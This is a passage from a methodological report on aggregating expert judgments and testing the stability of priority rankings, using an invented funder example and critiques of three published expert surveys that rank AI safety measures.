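independent experts. Seven people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 3.2 independent ones. Seven characters played by one model with a correlation of 0.8 would be worth 1.2, and a thousand of them would be worth only 1.25. These correlations are illustrative, but there is good reason to expect a high one when the same model, with the same training, writes and plays every character. Even different models make similar mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

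Members of human panels aren't fully independent either, since they read the same papers and recommend each other for surveys. But an analyst can recruit people from different fields and countries, and a human expert may know things that nobody has published. Asking a model to play a different expert gives it no new experience to draw on.

A simulated panel could still help the analyst find missing criteria or confusing questions before taking up real experts' time. Before using one for the scores, the analyst would need to show that its answers match those of human experts on similar questions, including those that divide the experts. Until then, the analyst should count the panel's answers as one opinion, however many simulated experts it includes.

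### When to report separate rankings

Pooling works best when experts understand a factual question the same way and their errors are largely independent. Averaging their answers then removes some of the error, and the analyst can report the average along with the spread of answers.

Before pooling experts' judgments, it helps to find out why they disagree. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about debates over AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the disputed premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. If experts disagree about definitions, the analyst should reword the question and ask again. If they disagree about facts or causes, pooling may be justified, but the results should show any wide split. If they disagree about values, the analyst should report separate rankings, because choosing between them is the decision-maker's job.

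Separate rankings also make sense when experts fall into distinct camps, when the pooled winner is nobody's first choice, or when two reasonable ways of averaging produce different winners. The groups should be based on the experts' answers or stated reasons, because sorting people by job title might hide a split that exists within every profession. An analyst can also resample the experts to check whether the result depends on who happened to be on the panel.

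In the invented example, separate rankings tell the funder much more than the pooled one:

| Weight on cost | First by expert 1's answers | First by expert 2's answers | First by pooled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | A: audits | C: incident reporting | Three-way tie |
| 10% | A | C | C |
| 50% | A | C | C |
| 70% | C | C | C |

With inverse-cost scores, incident reporting ranks first on expert 1's answers once cost has more than about 60% of the weight. A funder who cares that much about cost can choose incident reporting without deciding which expert is right. Below that point the choice depends on which expert is right, so the funder should look for evidence on how much risk audits and incident reporting remove. Interpretability research doesn't rank first for either expert at any weight. A funder with $3 million could avoid the choice by paying for both audits and incident reporting.

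## Testing how stable a ranking is

In the invented example, the top-ranked measure depends on how much weight the funder gives to cost and on which expert is right. *Sensitivity analysis* means changing inputs like these, or the method itself, to see whether the ranking changes.

### Stable for which decision?

Few rankings are stable in every respect, so the analyst should begin with what the funder plans to do. If the funder will pay for one measure, only first place matters. If it will pay for five out of 20, the order within the top five doesn't matter, but a swap between fifth and sixth changes what gets funded. Only a funder who plans to work down the list as money arrives needs the whole order to be stable.

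A ranking can be reliable for one of these purposes but not for another. Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*, tested the Global AI Index, in which the news company Tortoise Media ranks 62 countries on seven criteria. They replaced Tortoise's weights with random ones many times and built a new ranking from the results. The United States and China kept the first two places, but the United Kingdom fell from fourth to seventh, and Israel and Switzerland left the top ten. About 30% of all pairs of countries changed order. The choice of weights is therefore no reason to doubt which two countries lead, but it does affect the order of the United Kingdom and Germany.

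### Break-even weights

A *break-even weight* is the weight at which two options tie. On expert 1's answers, audits lead incident reporting by 0.436 on risk reduction, and incident reporting leads audits by 0.286 on inverse cost. If w is the weight on risk reduction, the two tie when

0.436 × w = 0.286 × (1 − w)

so w is 0.286 / (0.436 + 0.286), or 0.40. Audits rank higher above that weight and incident reporting below it. The same calculation for interpretability research and incident reporting gives 0.429 / (0.198 + 0.429), or 0.68. On expert 2's answers, incident reporting always leads, and interpretability research overtakes audits at 0.58. Together, these three weights give the order for every possible weight:

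| Weight on risk reduction (invented example) | Order, expert 1 | Order, expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.40 | C, A, B | C, A, B |
| 0.40 to 0.58 | A, C, B | C, A, B |
| 0.58 to 0.68 | A, C, B | C, B, A |
| Above 0.68 | A, B, C | C, B, A |

The funder doesn't need an exact weight, only to know which row it falls in.

Most people find it hard to say whether their weight is above or below 0.40. The break-even weight for audits and incident reporting also depends on the scale, and with the straight-line scores it is 0.25. An easier question is whether the extra risk reduction that expert 1 expects from audits is worth another $1 million.

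Scores and costs have break-even values too. With equal weights, inverse costs and expert 1's answers, audits rank above incident reporting until audits cost more than about $3.2 million. If the funder's accountants are sure that audits will cost less than $2.5 million, the exact cost won't change which of the two ranks higher.

When a ranking uses many criteria, a tiny change in weights may reverse the order of two options with close scores. Tortoise gave infrastructure a weight of 0.11 and operating environment 0.06. Campello and colleagues changed these to 0.12 and 0.05, which swapped Canada and South Korea in fifth and sixth place.

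### Why one change at a time is not enough

An analyst who changes each input separately and finds that audits always stay first may conclude that their lead is safe. Here is a case where that would be wrong:

| Inputs (invented example, expert 1) | Total for audits | Total for incident reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, audits cost $2M | 0.422 | 0.347 |
| Equal weights, audits cost $3M | 0.384 | 0.377 |
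| Risk reduction weighs 0.45, audits cost $2M | 0.408 | 0.369 |
| Risk reduction weighs 0.45, audits cost $3M | 0.367 | 0.402 |

Neither change alone puts incident reporting ahead, but the two together do.

The more inputs there are, the more combinations such a test misses. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues illustrate this in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, using a geometric argument from an earlier paper, *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*. Suppose three inputs can each vary over a range, so that every combination is a point in a cube. An analyst who starts at the centre and changes one input at a time tests only points inside the largest sphere that fits in the cube, and never reaches the corners, where several inputs are extreme at once. That sphere fills about half the cube, but with ten inputs the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the space.

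Saltelli and colleagues allow an exception for linear models, in which a change in one input has the same effect whatever the others are. A weighted sum is linear if only the weights or only the scores vary. If both vary, it is not linear, because it multiplies weights by scores, so the effect of a change in the cost score depends on the weight given to cost. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 subject areas and judged that 42% failed to explore the possible inputs properly.

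### Rank acceptability

Monte Carlo simulation, which SaferAI's risk models also use, repeatedly draws random values for all the uncertain inputs together and calculates the ranking each time. The version for multi-criteria rankings is *stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis* (SMAA). Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen designed it in *SMAA* (1998) for groups whose members can't or won't state their weights. The analyst works out which weights would make each option the winner, instead of asking for weights and calculating the winner.

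The 1998 method counted only how often each option came first. *SMAA-2* (Lahdelma and Salminen, 2001) extended the count to every place, because counting only first places can favour extreme options that lack majority support. For example, if option X comes first and Y last in half the simulations, the reverse happens in the other half, and Z is always second, then Z never wins but may be the best compromise.

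The *rank acceptability* of an option is the share of plausible inputs under which it takes a given rank. Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2023), in *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, write it for a sample of weights as

bʳ(a) = the sum of p(w) over all sampled weights w that put option a in rank r

where p(w) is the probability given to each set of weights. In most applications p(w) is the same for all of them, so bʳ(a) is just the number of runs in which a takes rank r, divided by the total number of runs.

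For the invented example, suppose that every weight on risk reduction from 0 to 1 is equally likely and that each expert is equally likely to be right. With only two criteria, the break-even weights give the answer without a simulation. Audits come first only if expert 1 is right and the weight is above 0.40, which happens in 0.5 × 0.60 of cases, or 30%. The full results are:

| Invented example | First | Second | Third |
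|---|---|---|---|
| A: audits | 30% | 49% | 21% |
| B: interpretability research | 0% | 37% | 63% |
| C: incident reporting | 70% | 14% | 16% |

The ranking's stability again depends on the decision. Incident reporting ranks first in 70% of cases. A funder who could afford any two measures would choose audits and incident reporting in the 63% of cases where interpretability research ranks last. The most common full order (incident reporting, audits, interpretability research) occurs in only 49% of cases.

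A funder who needs a single order can sort the options by average rank, one of two common approaches described in *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026). That puts incident reporting first at 1.46, audits second at 1.91 and interpretability research third at 2.63.

Lahdelma and colleagues defined two further numbers. An option's *central weights* are the average of the weights under which it wins, and its *confidence factor* is the chance that it wins if the funder adopts those weights. The central weight on risk reduction is 0.70 for audits and 0.41 for incident reporting. At 0.70, audits win only if expert 1 is right, so their confidence factor is 50%. At 0.41, audits still win narrowly if expert 1 is right, so incident reporting also has a confidence factor of 50%, even though it wins in 70% of all cases. Confidence factors this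 low are a sign that the scores are too uncertain to support a choice, even for a funder who has settled on its weights.

Saltelli and colleagues distinguish uncertainty analysis, which measures how much a result varies, from sensitivity analysis, which traces that variation to particular inputs. A common sensitivity measure is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned the true value of one input. In the invented example, learning which expert is right would remove 43% of the variance in whether audits come first, and fixing the weight would remove 28%. The remaining 29% comes from the two inputs acting together, since audits come first only if expert 1 is right and the weight is high enough.

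### How the assumptions drive the figures

It is tempting to read the 70% as the probability that incident reporting is the best measure. It is really the share of the analyst's assumed inputs that put incident reporting first, so different assumptions give a different figure. IMI PROTECT's *Stochastic Multi-criteria Acceptability Analysis (SMAA)*, part of a European project on the benefits and risks of medicines, describes three starting points for one drug: no information about the weights, a range for each weight, or only the order of the weights. The first three rows of this table apply them to the funder, and the last two change technical choices that few readers would notice:

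| Assumption (invented example) | A first | C first | B last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any weight equally likely | 30% | 70% | 63% |
| Weight on risk reduction between 0.3 and 0.5 | 26% | 74% | 100% |
| Risk reduction weighs more than cost | 50% | 50% | 27% |
| Each weight drawn separately from 0 to 1, then both rescaled | 34% | 66% | 71% |
| Any weight equally likely, straight-line scores | 38% | 62% | 72% |

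If the funder says only that risk reduction matters more to it than cost, incident reporting's clear lead becomes a tie. The ranking depends as much on trusting the experts equally. If every weighting of the criteria is equally likely, audits come first more often than incident reporting only if the funder is at least 83% sure that expert 1 is right.

Arcidiacono and colleagues object that the weights may not all be equally likely. A funder usually has some idea of its priorities, and if the analyst hasn't asked about them, part of the spread in the results comes from the analyst's ignorance rather than the funder's own uncertainty. They propose asking the funder to compare a few options it knows well, finding weights that fit its answers, and giving other weights less probability the further they are from those.

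The fourth row reflects a choice about how to draw simulated weights. *A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights for MCDM* (Danielson and Ekenberg, 2016) examined this choice while testing shortcuts that turn an order of criteria into numerical weights. Which shortcuts did well depended heavily on whether the computer drew weights that already added to 100%, or drew each separately and rescaled them. Separate draws produce more sets of nearly equal weights and fewer in which one criterion dominates. Campello and colleagues drew each weight separately, so their test put relatively little emphasis on lopsided weights.

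The way random scores are drawn can also distort a ranking. Dias and Vetschera, in *On generating utility functions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, studied cases where analysts know how options perform but not how much the decision-maker values each level of performance. A popular procedure draws random values and sorts them to match the order of the options. If four measures cost $1 million, $2 million, $4 million and $20 million, it makes the three steps between them equally valuable on average. Saving $1 million by choosing the cheapest measure over the second cheapest then counts as much as saving $16 million by choosing the third cheapest over the most expensive, only because the list has more cheap measures than expensive ones. Dias and Vetschera avoid this by first drawing a value for the middle of the cost range, then for the middle of each half, and so on.

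The method is still useful despite these objections. *Modelling uncertainty in stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis* (Durbach and Calder, 2016) reports simulations in which SMAA with limited information about preferences came fairly close to the ranking that full information would have given. A result that hardly changes across reasonable assumptions also deserves more trust than one that changes a lot. For example, interpretability research doesn't come first in any row of the table, because each expert thinks that some cheaper measure reduces risk more.

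Even that 0% is calculated as if the experts' answers were exact, so varying only the weights can't show how the ranking would change if an answer were different. If expert 1 had preferred interpretability research to audits by 2, instead of the reverse, and left the other two answers alone, the consistency ratio would be 0.09, still under the usual limit. But interpretability research would come first in 24% of cases and audits in none.

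### Leaving out experts and resampling the panel

A ranking can also change with the choice of experts. In a leave-one-out test, the analyst recalculates the ranking once for each expert, leaving out only that expert. If the top place changes when a particular expert is left out, the ranking depends on that person.

A single expert is less likely to change a ranking when the panel is large, but it can still happen. Many published tests of panel size come from the CHNRI method, named after the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative, in which experts judge whether research ideas meet each criterion by answering yes (1), no (0) or undecided (0.5). *Ideometrics* reports more than 200 published exercises using the method. Part VII of *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, which reviews the first 50, claims that no single participant can have a decisive influence on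 the final ranks. That is usually true of the overall pattern, but one participant can still reverse the order of two options with close scores. Suppose 40 experts give audits an average of 7.50 out of 10 and incident reporting 7.45. If one of them gave audits 10 and incident reporting 7, removing her scores lowers the average for audits to 7.44 and raises the average for incident reporting to 7.46, which puts incident reporting ahead.

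Leaving out one expert at a time can also miss the influence of a group. If five panel members work for the same laboratory and share its outlook, removing any one of them changes the ranking little because the other four remain. The analyst should also leave out all the experts from each employer, discipline or country in turn.

*Bootstrapping* estimates how much the ranking might change with a different panel from the same pool of experts. For a panel of 40, the computer draws 40 experts at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the ranking, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of a measure's scores across these runs gives an interval for its score, and the share of runs in which it ranks first shows how secure its place is. The computer must draw each expert's answers as a set, because one person's answers tend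 to be correlated.

The invented panel shows how little can be concluded from two experts. A quarter of the draws contain expert 1 twice, a quarter contain expert 2 twice, and half contain both. With equal weights, audits rank first when expert 1 appears twice. Incident reporting ranks first in the other 75% of draws, including the half in which the experts' views cancel out and cost decides the order. The 75% looks like solid support for incident reporting, although the panel is evenly split.

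According to *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*, Peige Song and Yajie Zhu proposed bootstrapped 95% intervals for CHNRI scores. They also improved the method's measure of agreement, which is now the exponential of the negative entropy of the answers. It equals 1 when everyone gives the same answer and one third when the panel splits evenly between yes, no and undecided. Agreement is worth reporting beside the interval because a score of 0.5 could come from 40 undecided experts or from 20 who answered yes and 20 who answered no.

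The number of experts needed for a stable ranking depends on how close the options are. Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, studied how many are enough by repeatedly sampling groups of 15 to 90 from a panel of 91. *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness*, a study with 42 experts, cites earlier simulations in which collective opinion largely settled once a panel had 40 or more, and concludes that this ensures stable rankings. But if individual answers on one criterion have a standard deviation of 0.4, the average from 42 experts has a 95% interval of about 12 percentage points either side. That is narrow enough to separate an idea at 90% from one at 50%, but two ideas at 81% and 79% could easily swap places with another panel.

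The ranking of two measures can be stable even when their intervals overlap. If every expert scores audits slightly above incident reporting, but some experts are generous and others harsh, the two intervals will overlap almost completely, yet audits will rank higher in every bootstrap run. The analyst should therefore count how often the order changes across runs instead of comparing intervals by eye.

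### Why a high rank correlation can mislead

Analysts often summarise these tests with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For Kendall's version, the analyst compares the two rankings pair by pair:

τ = 1 − 2 × (pairs in opposite order / all pairs)

The 30% of pairs that changed order in the Global AI Index therefore gives a correlation of about 0.4.

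Kendall's correlation treats all pairs alike, but a funder doesn't. Suppose a list has 20 measures, and so 190 pairs, and the funder will pay for the top five:

| Change between two runs | Correlation | New first place? | New funded set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd swap | 0.99 | Yes | No |
| 5th and 6th swap | 0.99 | No | Yes |
| 19th and 20th swap | 0.99 | No | No |
| The bottom ten reverse their order | 0.53 | No | No |

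The first three changes have the same correlation, but only the swap between fifth and sixth changes what this funder buys, and only the swap between first and second would matter to a funder who could pay for just one measure. The fourth has by far the lowest correlation but changes neither funder's choice. Correlation is even more misleading for long lists, because a few obviously strong and obviously weak measures can keep it high while the order near the funding line remains uncertain. It is more useful to report how often the top-ranked measure and the funded set stay the same.

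A close match to simulated rankings can also be weak evidence for a ranking if it was built from those simulations. Campello and colleagues recommend their new rankings of countries as more robust than Tortoise's. A typical simulation ordered about 10% of country pairs differently from their rankings, compared with about 25% for Tortoise's. But they built their rankings by putting one country above another whenever it ranked higher in most of those same simulations, so a close match was almost guaranteed and doesn't show that their rankings measure AI capacity any better.

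### Errors that resampling cannot find

Bootstrapping and leave-one-out tests deal with *sampling error*, the variation that comes from which experts were on the panel, but they can't detect *systematic bias*, an error that the whole panel shares. Suppose a measure deserves 6 out of 10, but experts tend to overrate it by one point. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2, a panel of 25 will typically produce an average near 7, with a 95% interval from about 6.2 to 7.8. A panel of 400 will narrow the interval to about 6.8 to 7.2, but its average will still be about one point too high.

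Bias can also come from who replies. For *Global research priorities to accelerate programming to improve early childhood development*, the organisers emailed 348 experts to ask for research ideas, and 74 (21.3%) responded. At that response rate, if 80% of respondents favoured a measure but only half of the others did, support among everyone invited would be 56%. Bootstrapping would still give an interval around 80%, because it resamples only the people who replied.

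Simulations have the same limitation. Saltelli and colleagues warn that analysts can't explore uncertainty in an assumption they leave fixed. For example, recalculating a ranking with a thousand sets of random weights can't show that half the panel misread a question.

To find bias, the analyst needs information from outside the panel's answers. She could ask test questions with known answers, follow up a sample of the people who didn't reply, or put the same questions to experts recruited in a different way. She could also ask half the panel a reworded version of each question to see whether the wording matters. None of these checks is guaranteed to find an error that the whole field shares.

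### What a published ranking should report

Health researchers have a checklist for this kind of work, the *Reporting guideline for priority setting of health research (REPRISE)*. Its developers drew on 26 existing frameworks and guidelines and 455 priority-setting studies, and settled on 31 items in ten domains, including who took part, how they set the priorities, and who had conflicts of interest. A ranking of AI safety measures needs the same basic information and some results on stability. At a minimum, it should report:

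- the exact wording of the questions and of each measure, and who chose the list
- how many experts the organisers invited, how many answered about each measure, how the organisers recruited them, and their conflicts of interest
- the scales, the weights, the formula and the treatment of missing answers
- each expert's answers, without names, so that others can repeat the calculation
- an interval for each score, and how often the first place and the funded set change when the analyst resamples the panel
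- the break-even weights for the leading measures, and the results of varying weights and scores together, with the assumed distributions
- any expert or group whose removal changes the first place or the funded set
- the biases that these tests could not have detected, such as a low response rate

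## Three published rankings of AI safety measures, examined

Since 2024, researchers have published at least three rankings of AI safety measures, covering safeguards that AI developers could adopt, areas of technical research, and projects to make AI systems more secure. All three are based on expert opinion, and none uses graded pairwise comparison. Each includes enough figures for outsiders to test some of its results. Calculations marked "own calculation" are this report's, based on the published figures.

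### Safeguards for developers, 2024

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which 76 of 303 invited specialists judged 27 safeguards. Their fields included AI safety, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. They rated how far they agreed that each safeguard would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, CBRN threats, and harmful bias. They also chose the ten safeguards they thought would work best together.

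The researchers named eight priorities:

| Safeguard | Share of experts who agreed it would work (lowest and highest of the four risks) |
|---|---|
| Incident reporting and security information sharing | 70% to 91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70% to 86% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66% to 75% |
| External review of a developer's testing | 63% to 83% |
| Third-party audits before release | 62% to 87% |
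| Risk-focused governance, such as a chief risk officer | 59% to 79% |
| Risk limits that trigger an immediate halt | 51% to 78% |
| Filtering of dangerous inputs and outputs | 51% to 84% |

The leading safeguard depends on the question used. Incident reporting had the most agreement, but audits were the most common choice for the combination of ten, included by almost two-thirds of the experts. Many of the gaps in the table are also small for a panel of 76 experts, where a share of 70% has a 95% interval of about ten points either side (own calculation).

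Uuk and colleagues point out that more than 40% of the experts included each of the eight priorities in their combinations. But because every expert chose ten of the 27 safeguards, the average safeguard had to appear in 37% of the combinations, whatever the experts thought (own calculation). Passing 40% only shows that a safeguard was slightly more popular than average. The two-thirds support for audits is much more meaningful because it is far above that average.

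The agreement figures show how many experts think a measure works, but not how well they think it works. They also don't account for cost, and Uuk and colleagues warn that an expert who agrees that a measure would reduce a risk may still oppose adopting it.

The experts had to assume that each safeguard was legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator. This made their answers easier to compare but excluded many of the reasons a safeguard might fail. In their comments on audits, experts mentioned the lack of standard evaluation methods and the difficulty of keeping auditors independent, but they were rating audits as if both problems had been solved.

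Experts could also mark a safeguard as "not feasible" if the science behind it was too immature. "Know your customer" screening, in which a company checks who its users are, drew the most objections, from 9% of experts. Banks have done this for decades, so some of the objectors were probably thinking of practical or political obstacles rather than immature science.

The panel has problems too. Uuk and colleagues counted every expert's rating for all four risks, so a discrimination specialist's opinion on nerve agents carried as much weight as a chemist's. People from industry made up 17% of those invited but only 8% (six people) of those who finished. Another 29 experts started the long questionnaire but gave up, and the researchers left out their answers.

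The paper's list of safeguards also mistakenly gives identical descriptions for "sharing safety cases" and "transparent governance structures". If the experts saw that text, they rated one safeguard twice under different names, which may have affected the results.

### Research areas, 2025

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked which areas of technical research a funder should support. They divided the field into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate those they knew about. Only 53 took part, supplying 546 assessments, about five per area.

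For each area, the researchers asked how strongly an expert agreed with two statements, on a scale from 1 to 5:

- *Importance*: solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- *Tractability*: an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

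An area's "promise" is its average importance multiplied by its average tractability, so the maximum is 25. Forecasting which new abilities AI models will gain as they grow scored highest, at 21.25. Most of the other high-ranking areas were evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

That first place depends on three importance ratings, all 5. If a fourth expert had answered 3, the area's importance would have fallen to 4.5 and its promise to 19.13, and the area would have tied for fourth with evaluations of cyberattack abilities (own calculation).

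Shrinkage, which pulls thinly supported averages towards a typical value, changes the order even more. The next table adds four notional ratings to every area, at 3.8 for importance and 3.5 for tractability, which are roughly the averages across all the ranked areas:

| Research area | Ratings (importance, tractability) | Published promise and rank | With four notional ratings (own calculation) |
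|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 3, 4 | 21.25 (1st) | 16.7 (3rd) |
| CBRN evaluations | 3, 3 | 20.22 (2nd) | 16.1 (8th) |
| Evaluating deception and scheming | 4, 4 | 20.19 (3rd) | 16.6 (4th) |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 9, 9 | 19.70 (4th) | 17.6 (1st) |
| Evaluating cyberattack abilities | 4, 4 | 19.13 (5th) | 16.1 (9th) |
| Detecting hidden abilities | 16, 16 | 18.59 (6th) | 17.5 (2nd) |

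The choice of four notional ratings is arbitrary, but two are enough to put oversight of AI agents first. The top two areas in the adjusted ranking also have far more raters than the others in the table and are among the five with the least disagreement. A funder who wanted a safe choice from this survey would do better with either of them than with the area that came first in the published ranking.

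By contrast, the numbering of the scale has little effect on this ranking, although it can change the order when ratings are multiplied. Recoding the answers from 1–5 to 0–4 leaves the top ten in the same order but moves "Mechanistic understanding and limits of LLM reasoning", which studies how language models reason internally, from 12th to 14th (own calculation). Before the recoding, that area was exactly tied with the one listed 13th.

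O'Brien and colleagues write that their 15 most promising areas averaged at least 4 on both questions, but two scored below 4 on tractability. Research on how language models reason averaged 3.5, and research on safety when several AI systems interact averaged 3.86. Applying the cut-off strictly still gives 15 areas (own calculation), because the areas ranked 16th and 19th meet it. One covers communication between AI systems and the other aligning AI with a plurality of values.

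### Disagreement and gaps in the research ranking

The averages hide some deep splits. O'Brien and colleagues report the variance of the ratings, which measures how widely they spread. The most disputed areas were:

| Research area | Raters (importance, tractability) | Average variance | Published rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 12, 12 | 2.80 | 45th |
| Analysis of features and circuits inside models | 7, 6 | 2.56 | 60th |
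| Data-centre security | 7, 7 | 2.21 | 34th |
| Limiting models' ability to do harmful tasks | 5, 5 | 2.00 | 62nd |
| Detecting hidden abilities (for comparison) | 16, 16 | 0.29 | 6th |

Experts disagreed sharply about the importance of research on verifiable architectures, which aims to build AI systems whose safety can be proved mathematically. Its average importance rating was 3.92, but only two sets of 12 ratings fit both that average and the published variance (own calculation). Seven or eight experts must have given the area the maximum of 5, three or four must have given it 1 or 2, and none can have given it 3. A funder should ask both camps for their reasons before giving the area middling priority.

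The ranking also leaves out 29 of the 105 areas because fewer than three experts answered one or both questions about them, so their absence doesn't mean that experts rated them low. The missing areas include all those on fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, as well as evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research. One of them is "auditing mechanisms", although audits were a favourite in the 2024 survey.

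O'Brien and colleagues let experts choose which areas to rate and asked them to pick those that matched their expertise. That should make the ratings better informed, but it also means people were often judging their own line of work. All but one of the 53 respondents gave at least one area 4 or more on both questions. The team takes this as a strong sign that there are good opportunities to fund, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because most researchers probably think their own field is important and could use $10 million. The survey was anonymous, so the team couldn't check how much this affected the results.

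The budget in the tractability question also affects the ranking. Strict control of access to a trained model's weights, the numbers that define it, scored 4.75 on importance but only 2.75 on tractability, and ranked 44th. A government with $500 million to spend on security should not dismiss this measure because of its rank. O'Brien and colleagues list such areas separately as long-term opportunities for larger funders.

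### Security projects, 2026

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks projects to protect AI systems from theft, sabotage and misuse, and to protect others from attacks that use AI. Most of the lead authors work at Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, or at RAND, a research organisation.

The team first interviewed five of the 30 experts it had invited and drew up a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen experts (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) then met for a workshop, where they suggested more projects and rated the combined list for importance from 1 to 5. Afterwards, another seven experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and two researchers counted the existing efforts they could find. The final list had 68 projects.

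Before averaging the importance ratings, Gekker and colleagues converted them to new values:

| Expert's rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value used in the average | −10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

They say these values reflect how the scoring guide described each level. There is a good case for the conversion, because averaging the original numbers would have been wrong if a 5 meant ten times as important as a 4. But the conversion makes the average depend almost entirely on how many experts answered 5.

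A national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first, with an importance score of 46.89. The published average and spread fit only one set of ratings: four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2 (own calculation). If one of the nine experts had rated it 4 instead of 5, its score would have fallen to 36.89 and its rank to seventh.

On the original scale, the deterrence strategy averages 4.0. Confidential computing, which keeps data and model weights encrypted or isolated while a computer uses them, averages 4.36 by the same kind of reconstruction. Confidential computing would rank first instead of fourth, and the deterrence strategy would be joint seventh at best. So first place depends on both the conversion and a single expert, but this doesn't prove the published order wrong, since the original scale ignores the tenfold steps.

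### Cost-effectiveness and the missing project

Gekker and colleagues calculated a second ranking from

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last factor assumes that all the efforts on a project share its value equally, so a project with four existing efforts offers a newcomer a fifth of the value. This is a reasonable way to favour neglected work when the quality of existing efforts is unknown, but ten weak efforts may leave more to do than one excellent effort. The researchers also acknowledge that they couldn't count confidential work in companies and governments.

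Importance has little influence on this ranking, so a funder who used it would be choosing measures mostly by how easy and neglected they were. An online hub for AI security resources ranked first, with an importance of 8.75 and a cost-effectiveness of 2.29. Confidential computing scored about five times as high on importance, at 42.73, but its cost-effectiveness was only 0.02. Dividing importance by cost-effectiveness shows that the denominator in its cost-effectiveness score is roughly 500 times as large as the hub's (own calculation).

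The published top-ten lists for importance and cost-effectiveness share only two entries: information and incident sharing, and a risk framework for AI agents. Both matches result from merging three projects into the sharing entry. Two of those projects were in the top ten for importance, and the third was in the top ten for cost-effectiveness. The merger also freed a place on the importance list for the agent framework, which had ranked 11th.

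In the original scores, the only project in both top tens was a set of protocols for auditing the security of AI companies and systems. It ranked eighth on importance and second on cost-effectiveness, with a score of 1.74. But it appears only in the published importance list. A note under the appendix's cost-effectiveness table acknowledges the omission, and the methods section doesn't clearly explain the reason. That section also lists the agent framework as a second overlap, but gives its importance rank as 11th. Anyone who reads only the main cost-effectiveness list will miss the project that did best on the two measures together.

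The omission is even odder because Irregular sells audits, along with tests in which specialists try to break into AI systems. Gekker and colleagues disclose this and say the company could benefit if people followed several of the recommendations. Its researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded a start-up that sells tools for monitoring AI agents. To manage these conflicts, RAND had independent reviewers read the disclosures first and then check the methods and recommendations for bias.

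The disclosure is unusually frank, but readers still can't tell whether the conflicts affected the ranking. The outside experts gave the scores, which limits the authors' influence, though the authors drafted the first list of projects and found participants partly through their own professional networks. Publishing each expert's scores anonymously, labeled by sector, would let others recalculate the ranking without the industry participants, who made up half the workshop.

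### Where the rankings agree

The three teams asked different questions about different lists, so nobody can average their results. But some similar measures appear on more than one list:

| Measure | Uuk and colleagues | O'Brien and colleagues | Gekker and colleagues, original scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Most often chosen for the combination | Too few ratings to rank | 8th on importance, 2nd on cost-effectiveness |
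| Sharing information about incidents and threats | Highest agreement | Not on the list | Threat intelligence: 2nd on importance |
| Confidential computing | Not a separate item | Importance 4.57, tractability 3.43, 23rd | 4th on importance, low cost-effectiveness |
| Formal verification (mathematical proof that a system is safe) | Not on the list | Importance 3.82, tractability 3.09, 54th | 10th on importance, low cost-effectiveness |

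Audits and information sharing did well on both lists that included them. This is some evidence that support for them doesn't depend on one panel or one way of asking. The evidence would be stronger if we knew the panels were independent, but some people may have taken part in more than one survey.

The entries for confidential computing are also consistent. Both groups thought it important but difficult, and its low place on two of the lists reflects the difficulty. The rankings do conflict on formal verification. The workshop experts put a version of it in their top ten for importance, while the 2025 respondents rated its importance about average. The wording may explain part of the gap, since the workshop project concerned proofs that an AI system can't take specific actions, such as copying itself to another computer.

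### What graded comparisons would add

Graded comparisons would fix some of these problems. They show how strongly an expert prefers one option to another, which agreement figures can't, and they cancel out any expert's tendency to rate everything harshly or generously. They would also help where ratings bunch together, as in the top nine research areas, five of which have the same tractability rating of 4.25.

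The main drawback of comparing measures directly is the time it takes experts. The 2024 survey, which 29 people abandoned, required 108 effectiveness ratings, one for each pairing of 27 safeguards with four risks. Comparing every pair of safeguards on each risk would take 1,404 answers. The best-worst method would take 204, still nearly twice as many as the survey. Comparing every pair of the 68 security projects would take 2,278 answers on importance alone.

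A better plan would be to use ordinary ratings to make a shortlist and graded comparisons to rank it. Comparing the eight priority safeguards in pairs for all four risks would take 112 answers, about as many as the original survey required. For the research areas, each expert could compare the three to seven areas within a category they know, which would take at most 21 answers per question. Those comparisons wouldn't show how areas in different categories rank against each other, so the organisers would also need experts who know several fields to compare areas across categories.

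Asking for comparisons would not have persuaded the 462 researchers who did not take part in the 2025 survey to respond, and a longer questionnaire might have reduced participation further.

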